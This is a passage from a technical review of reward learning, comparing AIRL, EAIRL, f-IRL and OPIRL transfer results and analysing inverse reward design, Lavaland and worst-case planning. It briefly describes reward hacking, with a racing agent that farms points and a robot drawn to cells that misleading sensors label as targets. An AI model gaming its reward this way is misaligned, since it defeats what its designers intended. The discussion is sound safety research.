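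This is the cleanest of their results because the experimenters computed the policies by value iteration, a planning method that works well at this size, so a low score points to the reward rather than to poor policy optimization. The experiment is also close to the ideal case for a state-only reward. When outcomes are random, Theorem 5.1 needs the stronger condition, described in the previous section, that only a constant potential has the same average over next states for every action. In a random MDP of this size, the four actions in each state impose three equations on the potential, which makes 48 equations for 16 unknowns. With transition probabilities drawn at random, a constant is almost certainly the only solution.

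In the maze, the agent is a point that must reach a goal on the far side of a wall. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right at test time. Only the policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. State-action rewards led the agent along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The maze is a hard test because the new route crosses ground where the expert never went. During training, the discriminator would have labelled any visit there as the learner's, so g could have ended up penalizing that whole side of the maze. Fu and colleagues' map of the learned reward showed little shaping, which is consistent with the successful transfer.

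In the last test, a simulated ant learned to run forwards on four legs, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the disabled joints had a gear ratio of 1, compared with 150 for the others, which made them about 150 times harder to move. The intact ant ran with its body turned sideways. After retraining on AIRL's state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations.

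| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state | reached the goal consistently | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | followed the old, blocked route | did not move forwards |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | no learned reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The numbers are averages over five runs, with no measure of spread. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Its scores are weak evidence about transfer because, according to Fu and colleagues, it did not learn good rewards even for the original tasks.

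On the disabled ant, AIRL scored 130.3, well below the 315.5 reached with the true reward. If GAIL's −58.8 is taken as the score of an ant that makes no progress, the learned reward produced about half of the possible improvement from that score to the true-reward score. Fu and colleagues describe behaviour in their transfer tests as "optimal or near-optimal", which overstates the ant's result.

The GAIL row gives results for a policy transferred to the new environments without retraining. On the maze, it still scored higher than both policies retrained on GAN-GCL's rewards, which shows that retraining with a bad enough reward can be worse than not retraining at all.

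### A reward that includes actions

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) argued in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that AIRL's state-only restriction limited the ant's performance. The true reward in walking tasks includes a penalty for large motor torques, which a function of the state alone can't represent. When they retrained the ant on AIRL's state-only reward, it moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

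Their alternative, EAIRL, keeps AIRL's discriminator but lets the reward depend on the action. It replaces the free function h with a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. EAIRL also uses empowerment when training the policy, to keep it from fitting the demonstrations too closely. On the disabled ant, EAIRL's reward led to a score of 348.4, compared with 175.5 for AIRL's state-only reward and 432.7 for the true reward. In the maze, the scores were −7.01, −8.07 and −4.98, in the same order.

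These results broadly confirm the ones for AIRL, since the state-only version again did far better than the state-action version, which scored 46.1 on the ant and −19.28 in the maze. But EAIRL's own success is hard to square with the theory. Suppose training converges and f equals the advantage. With a potential Φ that the algorithm has set equal to empowerment, the learned reward must be

r(s, a) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

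where V is the state value and s′ is the next state under the training dynamics. Any part of V that Φ doesn't capture stays in the reward and is tied to the old environment. It disappears only if empowerment and value differ by a constant, and there is no reason why they should. Value in a maze is highest at the goal, while empowerment is highest wherever the agent has the most places to go.

The extra term in the policy's training may keep the algorithm from reaching this solution, or the leftover part may have happened to be harmless for these two changes. Two tasks with five runs each can't distinguish these explanations. A maze with its open areas far from the goal would be a more demanding test.

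### Retraining with newer algorithms

Fu and colleagues trained their robot policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns only from fresh experience and needs a lot of it. Most later studies used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores and reuses old experience. AIRL worked less well with SAC than with TRPO.

Arnob adapted AIRL to SAC and ran it ten times with different random seeds. In a comparison of four variants on a single seed, the best one used a state-only reward and trained the policy on g alone, without the −log π term. The algorithm imitated the expert well on several robots. It also solved the altered maze after retraining, though results varied a lot between runs. Retraining failed on the disabled ant.

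Arnob suspects that the changes to the ant's legs happened to suit the original algorithm, and suggests trying other proportions. But in the same paper, SAC with the true reward averaged 1,089 on this body, so SAC can learn to move it. The learned reward or the retraining procedure is more likely at fault. Arnob started retraining from the policy that had already learned the original task, and notes that this policy explored little. In the maze, letting an expert run for up to 100 steps before the learner took over improved results, but that help does not come from the reward. Retraining a fresh policy on the ant would show whether the reward was at fault.

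Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, question whether AIRL's reward is suitable for reuse at all. Fu and colleagues had argued that training the discriminator amounts to fitting the maximum-entropy model of the expert. Their derivation treats exp(f) as the action probabilities of the best policy for the current reward, but Ni and colleagues point out that this is correct only once the policy matches the expert. Before then, AIRL may be optimising something else, so there is no guarantee about g if training stops before full convergence.

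The paper's own algorithm, f-IRL, trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visits, and raises the reward along trajectories through states where the expert spends more time than the policy does. It has no discriminator of the form described above. Its reward is state-only from the start, which the paper justifies by citing Theorem 5.1.

Before changing any dynamics, Ni and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the same environment. With a single demonstration, policies trained on f-IRL's rewards earned 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. Policies trained on rewards from an updated version of Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, with a neural network as the reward, earned 79% to 96%. Their SAC-based reimplementation of AIRL imitated the expert so badly on three of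 the robots that they did not test its rewards there. On the fourth, a two-legged "cheetah", the new policy earned −3% of the expert's return.

On the disabled ant, f-IRL's reward led to a return of 141.1, and the maximum-entropy method's reward led to 145.5. The paper also lists AIRL at 130.3, but Ni and colleagues took that number from Fu and colleagues because they could not match it in their own runs. They list GAIL at −29.9, but that is its score in the maze, not on the ant. A later table gives f-IRL 232.5, but this is the result from the best seed, with up to 50 demonstrations, so it is not comparable with averages.

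The maximum-entropy method has neither AIRL's discriminator nor its separate potential, but like AIRL and f-IRL, it learns a reward that depends only on the state. Its result suggests that this restriction accounts for much of the transfer on this task, and that adversarial training contributes little.

In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) kept AIRL's discriminator but trained both the reward and the policy on stored experience. They added a second altered ant, with legs twice as long, and ran every method on five seeds.

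| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with doubled legs | Ant with two shortened legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.4 ± 2.2 | 5,419.4 ± 64.8 | 729.9 ± 9.1 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 ± 1.2 | 2,024.1 ± 1,434.5 | 621.9 ± 5.0 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 ± 31.0 | 554.4 ± 317.0 | 463.1 ± 113.6 |
| AIRL | −44.4 ± 12.0 | −42.8 ± 32.3 | −9.1 ± 33.0 |
| DAC, policy transfer | −32.1 ± 2.9 | −4.1 ± 25.0 | −39.4 ± 18.9 |

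DAC is a method related to GAIL that uses stored experience to imitate the expert. Hoshino and colleagues call OPIRL's performance on the ants near-optimal. This is fair for the ant with shortened legs but not for the one with doubled legs, where the average score is about 3,400 below the score with the true reward. Scores for the doubled legs also vary so much that five runs can estimate the average only to within several hundred points.

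AIRL failed on all three tasks, but these failures are little evidence about whether its rewards transfer, because its policy hadn't learned to walk even on the intact ant. It scored −44.0 there with one demonstration and 21.7 with sixteen, while the expert scored 4,875.1. A reward learned alongside such a policy is unlikely to train another one successfully. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limit of a million steps of interaction.

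f-IRL again did reasonably well on the ant, the only case in which Ni and colleagues had tested it under changed dynamics. In the maze, however, its reward led to a score of −120.0, far below the −32.1 from keeping the old policy unchanged. A state-only reward evidently does not guarantee transfer in practice, even in an environment this simple. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods had too little interaction or recovered the reward poorly in the original environment, but they do not say which applied to f-IRL.

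### Why the scores are hard to compare

The scores on the ant with two impaired legs, collected from all of these studies, show how much depends on who ran the experiment.

| Study | Learned reward | Score after retraining | Score with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 175.5 | 432.7 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | EAIRL | 348.4 | 432.7 |
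| Arnob | AIRL with SAC | failed | 1,089 |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL | 141.1 | 315.5 |
| Hoshino and colleagues | f-IRL | 463.1 | 729.9 |
| Hoshino and colleagues | AIRL | −9.1 | 729.9 |
| Hoshino and colleagues | OPIRL | 621.9 | 729.9 |

The last column should be the same in every row, but it varies by more than a factor of three. Differences in the simulated body may explain some of this, since Hoshino and colleagues built their ants from another version of the robot. But Arnob used the environments of Fu and colleagues, and SAC scored 1,089 there with the true reward, whereas TRPO had scored 315.5. If both papers use the same scoring method, the original "ceiling" of 315.5 was far below what the disabled ant can achieve.

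Ni and colleagues trained their new policies with SAC, but the figure they give for the true reward, 315.5, is identical to the one Fu and colleagues obtained with TRPO. The f-IRL result of 141.1 is about 174 below that figure and about 948 below 1,089. The larger gap is the better estimate of suboptimality, provided the environments are the same.

The comparison is less clear for AIRL, because SAC might also score above 130.3 when trained on AIRL's original reward. An agent can learn easily from a slightly wrong reward with helpful shaping but struggle with a correct reward that is flat almost everywhere. Training TRPO and SAC on the same frozen rewards would help separate the quality of a reward from the difficulty of learning from it.

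AIRL's record in the maze is just as mixed. Fu and colleagues and Qureshi and colleagues successfully retrained policies on its state-only reward, and Arnob did so with large variation between runs. Hoshino and colleagues got −44.4, and Gleave and colleagues found that the frozen reward failed even with the wall in its old place (see the first section). These groups used different code, training algorithms and amounts of experience, so any claim that AIRL's reward transfers is about particular implementations as much as the method. The disagreement does not show that the original result was wrong.

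The changes to the environments are also few and chosen by hand. The wall moves from one side to the other, and the ant loses its two front legs. Both changes are severe enough to make a copied policy fail, but they reveal little about how performance declines as the dynamics move further from the original. Moving the wall in small steps or weakening the legs by varying amounts would measure that decline at several points instead of one. The random MDPs come closest to sampling changes fairly, but their dynamics don't resemble those of a robot.

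The true rewards in these tests give an advantage to methods that assume a state-only reward. In the random MDPs the true reward depends only on the state, in the maze the aim is to be at a certain place, and on the ant it is mostly to move forwards. The ant's torque penalty is the only part of these rewards that clearly depends on actions, and on that task Qureshi and colleagues saw the state-only reward produce a robot that flipped over. A fairer comparison would include a task like the taxi driver's hard left turn, where the expert dislikes the manoeuvre itself.

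## Inverse reward design and hazards absent from training

Moving a wall or disabling two legs changes what an agent's actions do, but it doesn't put a new kind of thing in the agent's path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design (IRD) for new kinds of hazards, such as lava. IRD starts from a reward written by a person rather than from demonstrations, and it keeps a range of possible values for anything absent from the environment the person was writing for.

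"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for reaching a pot of gold quickly and keeping off the grass. This is a proxy reward, meaning the reward a designer writes down, which may differ from the true reward outside the situations the designer had in mind. Alice's proxy has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight through lava. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the proxy as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she wrote it for. That environment had no lava, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is harmless.

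### A model of the designer

In IRD the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features. If φ(ξ) lists how many target, dirt, grass and lava cells the path ξ contains, its reward is w·φ(ξ), which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Let w be the true weights, v the weights in Alice's proxy and M the training environment. A robot that plans with v in M produces paths with certain average feature counts, written φ(v). The model assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to a high true return in the training environment:

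P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy for M. Suppose one proxy would lead to a path worth 0.8 to Alice and another to a path worth −0.2. With β = 2, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the first. With β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one of the best proxies for M. The proxy enters the formula only through φ(v), the behaviour it produces in M, so two proxies that lead to the same behaviour there give the same evidence about w, even if their weights differ.

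Bayes' rule turns this model around:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v′)) dv′

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each set of true weights before the robot sees a proxy. Z(w) sums the exponential over every proxy v′ that Alice could have written. It is needed because a high return under w is evidence for w only if other proxies would have led to lower returns. Suppose a candidate w adds 10 to the value of everything the robot could do. The exponential for Alice's proxy grows, but Z(w) grows by the same factor, so the added value doesn't make w more probable.

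Z(w) is hard to compute because each φ(v′) requires solving a planning problem, and there are very many or infinitely many proxies. The calculation cannot leave Z(w) out, because it depends on w. Statisticians call this kind of posterior "doubly intractable" because it has an overall normalising constant as well as Z(w).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of alternative proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself, as if Alice had written her true weights down. A plausible reason is that a designer with true weights w can hardly do better than to write w, so a sum without it may miss its largest term. The other approximation adds up over paths instead of proxies:

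Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

With this normaliser, IRD is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL on simulated demonstrations. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. Only the behaviour that the proxy produces in training affects the inference, so IRD inherits the ambiguities of IRL. This ambiguity is useful when the robot is about to encounter a hazard absent from training, such as lava.

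### Why the lava weight stays open

If M contains no lava, every path in it has a lava count of 0. The lava weight is then multiplied by 0 in every exponent, in both the numerator and Z(w), so the likelihood is the same for a lava weight of −100 as for one of +100. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior on it is the same as the prior. A prior could also link the weights, for instance by giving similar values to terrains of similar colour, and then what the robot learns about grass or dirt would shift its beliefs about lava.

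The same holds if Alice did write a lava weight, perhaps because her software required a number for every terrain code and she typed 0. The number had no effect on behaviour in M, so under this model it is no evidence about what she wants. But if M had contained lava and the proxy had led the robot around it, some paths would have crossed the lava and some alternative proxies would have led the robot across it. Z(w) would then have depended on the lava weight, and the detour would have counted as evidence that lava is bad.

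As an example of how a robot can plan with an uncertain weight, suppose that reaching the target adds 1 to the reward, each dirt cell subtracts 0.1, and the lava weight is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. A short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells.

| Route | Lava = −1 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
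| Short route | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Detour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the lava route, just as it would if it optimised the proxy literally with a lava weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this holds generally, because planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. Uncertainty therefore protects the robot only if its planning method penalises uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

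If the three probabilities are right, the cautious detour is worth 0.5 less on average than crossing the lava, so the robot that crosses makes the better choice. Worst-case planning therefore needs another justification, such as a suspicion that the prior understates how bad a new terrain can be. A more pessimistic prior could also lead the robot to avoid the lava without worst-case planning. If lava were worth −100 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, its average would be −1, and even the robot that plans on averages would go around.

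Worst-case planning also depends on the prior, but only on its lower end. If the lowest lava weight under the prior were −0.4, the short route would be worth at least 0.3 and the cautious robot would cross.

Some planning rules are less cautious than assuming the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small grid in which the reward of one tile is unknown. The prior for that reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the single demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or going around it. When the agent plans with the average reward, it values crossing at 8.0 and starting the detour at 5.2, so it crosses. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it goes around. The tile was part of the grid where the expert acted,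 so unlike lava it was not wholly outside the data. A strict worst case would make little sense with this prior because a normal distribution has no lowest value, and a planner that used the worst of a random sample would become more cautious as it drew more samples.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice's problem. The robot moves in four directions on a grid. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, with the same ratio of dirt to grass as in training. The map generator tends to give neighbouring cells the same terrain, forming patches, and keeps the amount of lava roughly constant across test maps.

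The experiment measures the share of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell on the test map. It compares a robot that optimises the proxy literally with robots that compute an IRD posterior using one of the two approximations, then plan for the worst case over weights sampled from it. The lava rate is a narrower measure than suboptimality, which the retraining tests use. A robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect score, so a low lava rate does not by itself mean that the robot completed its task.

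The simplest condition gives the robot a separate label for each of the four terrains, including lava. The proxy therefore has a lava weight, but nothing in training depended on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the resulting failure a negative side effect, because the designer left out something that matters. They report that the IRD robots avoided the lava and substantially outperformed the robot that took the proxy literally, but they show the rates only in a bar chart, with no figures in the text.

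In this condition, the experimenters drew the proxy at random instead of having a human or simulated designer choose a good one. This is a weakness because the IRD model assumes that designers favour proxies that work well in training, and random proxies do not test whether that assumption leads to sensible conclusions about grass and dirt. It does not undermine the lava result, because the posterior on the lava weight is the same whatever the proxy contains.

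### Two sensors that stop agreeing

Another condition models reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The usual example is a racing game in which points and winning go together when the designer writes the reward, but the agent later finds a spot where it can collect points forever without finishing the race.

In Lavaland, the robot gets six features, three from each of two sensors. Each sensor labels a cell as grass, dirt or target, and both are always correct in training. On the test map, the first sensor labels lava as grass and the second labels it as target.

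Training can identify only the sum of the two sensors' weights for each terrain. Suppose that sum is 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, and that the first sensor reads lava as grass while the second reads it as the target. A lava cell is then worth 1 if all the weight belongs to the second sensor, −0.2 if it all belongs to the first, and −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 if it is split evenly. The real target is worth 1 under every split, because both sensors agree about it. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes to the real target, while the behavior of a robot that takes the designer's reward literally depends on how the designer happened to divide the weight.

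Planning on averages helps in this condition, but not reliably. With an even split and dirt at −0.1 per cell, a robot that could stop at either the lava cell or the real target would still choose the lava cell if the target were seven or more cells further away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the IRD robots went to the deceptive cells less often than the literal robots did. A later section describes how misleading features can enter rewards learned from preferences in much the same way.

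### Terrain without labels

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a ready-made label for lava gives the robot most of the solution. In their two harder conditions, the robot is never told which terrain it is on. Instead, each cell produces 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. Lava has its own distribution, which the designer never sampled. The designer intends values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and can turn them into a proxy reward in one of two ways.

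With raw observations, the designer collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to the intended reward. This function gives lava some arbitrary value. The results essentially matched those with labelled terrain, and the IRD robot avoided lava even though its input had no label for it.

A rough explanation is that the average observations of three terrains can determine at most three combinations of the 50 weights. Random variation within each terrain may determine some others, but the reward for lava's average observation will usually depend on combinations that remain undetermined. The candidate reward functions then assign different values to lava, so a risk-averse planner avoids it.

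In the classifier-output condition, the designer trains a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, and assigns the intended values to those labels. Every method did much worse in this condition. The classifier has no category for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If each lava cell had a 10% chance of being labeled a target, a map with ten lava cells would contain at least one false target 65% of the time.

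Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the IRD robot's difficulty to the inference. The proxy produces its training behaviour through the classifier, a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference has to find linear rewards that reproduce this behaviour and also work out how uncertain those rewards are. Finding such rewards is much easier with raw observations. This result is concerning because rewards built on a classifier's output are common in practice, and the example that motivated the paper was one of them.

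### What counts as the worst case

Planning for the worst case leaves two choices open, and both affected the results in Lavaland. One is the reference point for comparing routes. In the lava example, the robot took the detour because the short route could be worth −0.3. Suppose the robot instead measures every route against the short one, separately under each candidate reward.

| Route, measured against the short route | Lava = −1 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +1 | Worst case |
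|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the zero points moved, the worst case is missing something good, so the cautious robot walks into the lava. Each candidate reward still ranks the two routes as it did before, and a robot that plans on the average of the candidates would choose the same route as before. Worst-case planning is affected because it compares one candidate's worst outcome with another's, and that comparison depends on where each reward's zero point is set, which is arbitrary.

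Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three reference points. Fixing the value of the starting state at zero inclines the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Subtracting the value of the average training path inclines it to do what it would have done in training. A more complicated option compares each path with all the paths available in the environment. Using the average training path worked best. They think this is probably because the training and test maps were so similar that a familiar kind of route usually existed, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

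The other choice is whether to find the worst candidate reward once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose lava and mud are both unfamiliar terrains, and one candidate reward gives lava −1 and mud +1 while the other reverses these values. A path with one cell of each totals 0 under either candidate, so its worst case over the whole path is 0. If the planner instead takes the worst case at each step, it scores both the lava and the mud at −1, for a total of −2, even though neither candidate penalizes both.

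The per-step version is more practical because it gives each state a single pessimistic reward, which an ordinary planning algorithm can use. The whole-path version is no longer a standard MDP and needs a different method. The per-step version was also substantially more robust in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this had to do with their limited samples from the posterior. Suppose that lava and mud are each dangerous in one candidate out of ten, independently, and that the planner draws 20 candidates. The chance of drawing at least one candidate in which lava is dangerous is 88%, and the chance is the same for mud. The chance of drawing at least one in which both are dangerous is only 18%. A per-step planner can take each danger from a different candidate, so its excessive pessimism partly makes up for the small sample.

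Inverse Reward Design chose its planning method in a preliminary comparison on the same two labelled conditions as the main experiment, so the main results in those conditions may slightly overstate how well the method performs.

### Worst-case planning without a prior

In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) write that IRD applies worst cases "maybe too pessimistically", and they look for a policy that does well under one reward for the whole environment. Their method also does not use a probability distribution. It considers every reward under which an expert policy comes within ε of the best possible return, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst return over this set is highest. The paper proves that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, given an exact planner, and also offers a faster approximate method.

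The agent aims for the highest guaranteed value rather than imitating the expert. In the paper's example, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. The agent takes the second route because it is worth 90 under either reward, while the expert's route might be worth only 70.

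Huang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a problem much like Lavaland. The expert acted in a 10 × 10 grid with four of five terrain types, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with all five. The agent avoided the fifth terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. When moves had random outcomes, it also stayed farther from the unknown terrain. The baseline policy was again easy to beat. It used the true weights for the familiar terrains and a random weight for the new one.

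The method still has to assume how bad lava is. Huang and colleagues confine every weight to the range from −1 to 1, so an unfamiliar terrain counts as −1, which determines how far the robot will go to avoid it. With dirt at −0.1 a cell and the target at +1, a robot facing the short route of the earlier example would accept a detour of up to twelve dirt cells but not one of fourteen. If lava destroys the robot, it should accept longer detours than this.

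A second experiment shows how more data can remove unnecessary caution. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with two blocks of unknown effect added to the track, one on each side. The agent first learned from an expert who had seen only the blue block and kept away from it, and it stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks. A second expert, who had seen only the yellow block, readily moved towards it. When the agent learned from both experts, it used a wider range that extended past the yellow block.

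### When caution goes too far

Without such data, worst-case planning treats new hazards and new opportunities alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold it had never seen as readily as it avoids lava. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a single-author preprint, shows that cautious planning can reduce return. It compares four cautious planners on 12 × 12 grids. Two used the worst case at each step across 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The other two subtracted the variance of each state's reward, multiplied by 1 or 100, from its average. The planner with a multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of true return and certainty. But while the robot was still unsure of the reward,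 this planner chose very safe routes that earned much less than routes planned using the average reward. The shortfall disappeared at about the point when planning with the average also became optimal.

Cautious planning reduced variance in these experiments but also lowered true return. In a version where new features appeared over time, the cautious routes had roughly half the variance of the others while uncertainty was high. Whether the lower variance justifies the lost return depends on how bad the rare outcomes are, which a simple average over random grids does little to measure. With the stronger settings, the robot tended to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that the robot could even prefer a certain loss. If a planner subtracts 100 times the variance, an action worth 5 on average with a variance of 1 counts as −95, so the robot would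 prefer an action certain to return −5.

In the lava example, the variance of the lava weight is 2/3. Subtracting the full variance lowers the short route's value from 0.7 to about 0.03, so the robot takes the detour. Subtracting half the variance would lower the value only to about 0.37, and the robot would cross the lava. The data don't determine what multiple of the variance to subtract.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) makes the trade-off explicit by weighting the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst candidates. For the worst third of candidates, this is −0.3 on the short route and 0.2 on the detour. If λ is the weight on the overall average, the short route is worth 0.7λ − 0.3(1 − λ) = λ − 0.3, which exceeds the detour's 0.2 when λ is above 0.5, so the robot then crosses the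 lava. The method can also measure returns relative to those of the expert's demonstrations, which is another way to set the reference point. It solves small problems by linear programming, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions. Someone still has to choose λ and the fraction.

### Hazards that the features cannot express

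This protection requires candidate rewards to disagree about the hazard, and sometimes they can't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that perceives terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose the target is yellow, which is an equal mixture of red and green light, the grass is pure green and the lava is pure red. A linear reward gives yellow the value of red plus the value of green. If training has settled that the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, then lava must be worth 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. Every candidate that fits the training data therefore values lava above the target, so the posterior shows no uncertainty about lava and even the most cautious planner would head for it.

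A richer class of rewards can avoid this problem. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks on the same rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the collection serves as a rough posterior. The planner repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy on the k networks under which it does worst. This is close to worst-case planning when k = 1 and N is large, and it optimizes the average across networks when k = N.

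This approach was tested on a driving task in which the car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in the ditch, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. In the test, they also appeared on the road. Policies optimised for the average reward drove at full speed almost all the time. More cautious planners drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often. No data showed that an obstacle on the road was bad, but some of the networks had generalised from obstacles in the ditch, and the cautious planner acted on their predictions.

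Their simpler task is relevant to the choice between per-step and whole-path planning. An agent had to name handwritten digits for a reward of 1, or ask for help for a guaranteed 0.25. They then showed it pictures of clothing. With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of the pictures when it planned for each one separately, but on at most 29% when it used a single policy for all of them. With a single policy, the planner looks for a network that does badly on average over all the pictures, which resembles the need in whole-path planning for one sample to contain every danger at once. An agent that used only one network asked for help less than 2% of the time.

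This method also depends on a prior, which is implicit in the networks' random initialization and training. Nothing guarantees that the networks will disagree about a new hazard. If all 2,000 had learned that the road is good whatever lies on it, the cautious planner would have driven into the obstacles too. Caution also depended on the amount of data. With 1% of the digit images, the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always gave the same reward, and lowering k did not make the agent more likely to ask.

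### Costs and assumptions that remain

IRD has to solve planning problems during inference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck for anything larger than a small grid. Bajgar and colleagues get around a similar obstacle in IRL by inferring the value Q(s, a) of each action under the best policy and deriving the reward from it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

Computing rewards from values takes one step, whereas computing values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The method works on Atari games from raw pixels. It learns from demonstrations, but one of the IRD approximations turns a proxy reward into simulated demonstrations, so something similar might work for written rewards.

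On larger tasks, however, the original problem returns in another form, because the uncertainty is estimated by a neural network that learns to do so only on the states it sees in training. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend training it on additional states that the expert did not visit. If a terrain is missing from those states too, the network's uncertainty estimate for it is also an extrapolation.

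*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case approach but drops the model of the designer. Its method plans for the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, and assumes the true reward is among them. It therefore relies on an assumption about how closely the proxy matches what people want instead of one about how they write rewards, and it is not obvious which is easier to check.

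Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test the claim about people in Lavaland. The proxies were random in the labelled conditions, and the experimenters set the intended values themselves in the others. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as independent random errors. If an engineer always underestimates the damage to grass, she makes the same mistake in every proxy, and a robot that collected many of her proxies would only become more confident in the wrong weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and experiments with human designers to later work.

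## Studies with human designers and follow-up questions

Engineers rarely keep the first reward they write. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how eight teams said they had designed the rewards in their published driving research. All eight had written a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. Inverse reward design (IRD), by contrast, uses only one finished proxy reward. Later researchers tried to learn more from the designer during the design process, and some tested their methods with people.

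### A separate reward for each environment

When a designer tunes one reward for several environments, a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They call this independent design, and the usual approach joint design.

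Averaging the separate rewards would not work, because each reward only has to produce the right behaviour in its own environment. For a garden with no gravel, a designer might give grass a weight of −2 and leave gravel at 0. For a driveway with no grass, she might give gravel −20 and leave grass at 0. The average makes gravel ten times as bad as grass, even though she never compared the two and a gravel weight of −2 might have produced the same route up the driveway.

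Ratner and colleagues instead apply the IRD model of the designer to each environment and multiply the results:

P(w | v₁, …, v_N, M₁, …, M_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N)

Here w is the true weights and vᵢ is the designer's proxy for environment Mᵢ. Suppose one candidate for w gives two proxies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.10, so with equal priors the first candidate has a posterior probability of 64%. The formula assumes that, given the true weights, the designer writes each proxy independently of the others. The robot then plans with the average weights, so it doesn't avoid risk as the worst-case planners in Lavaland do.

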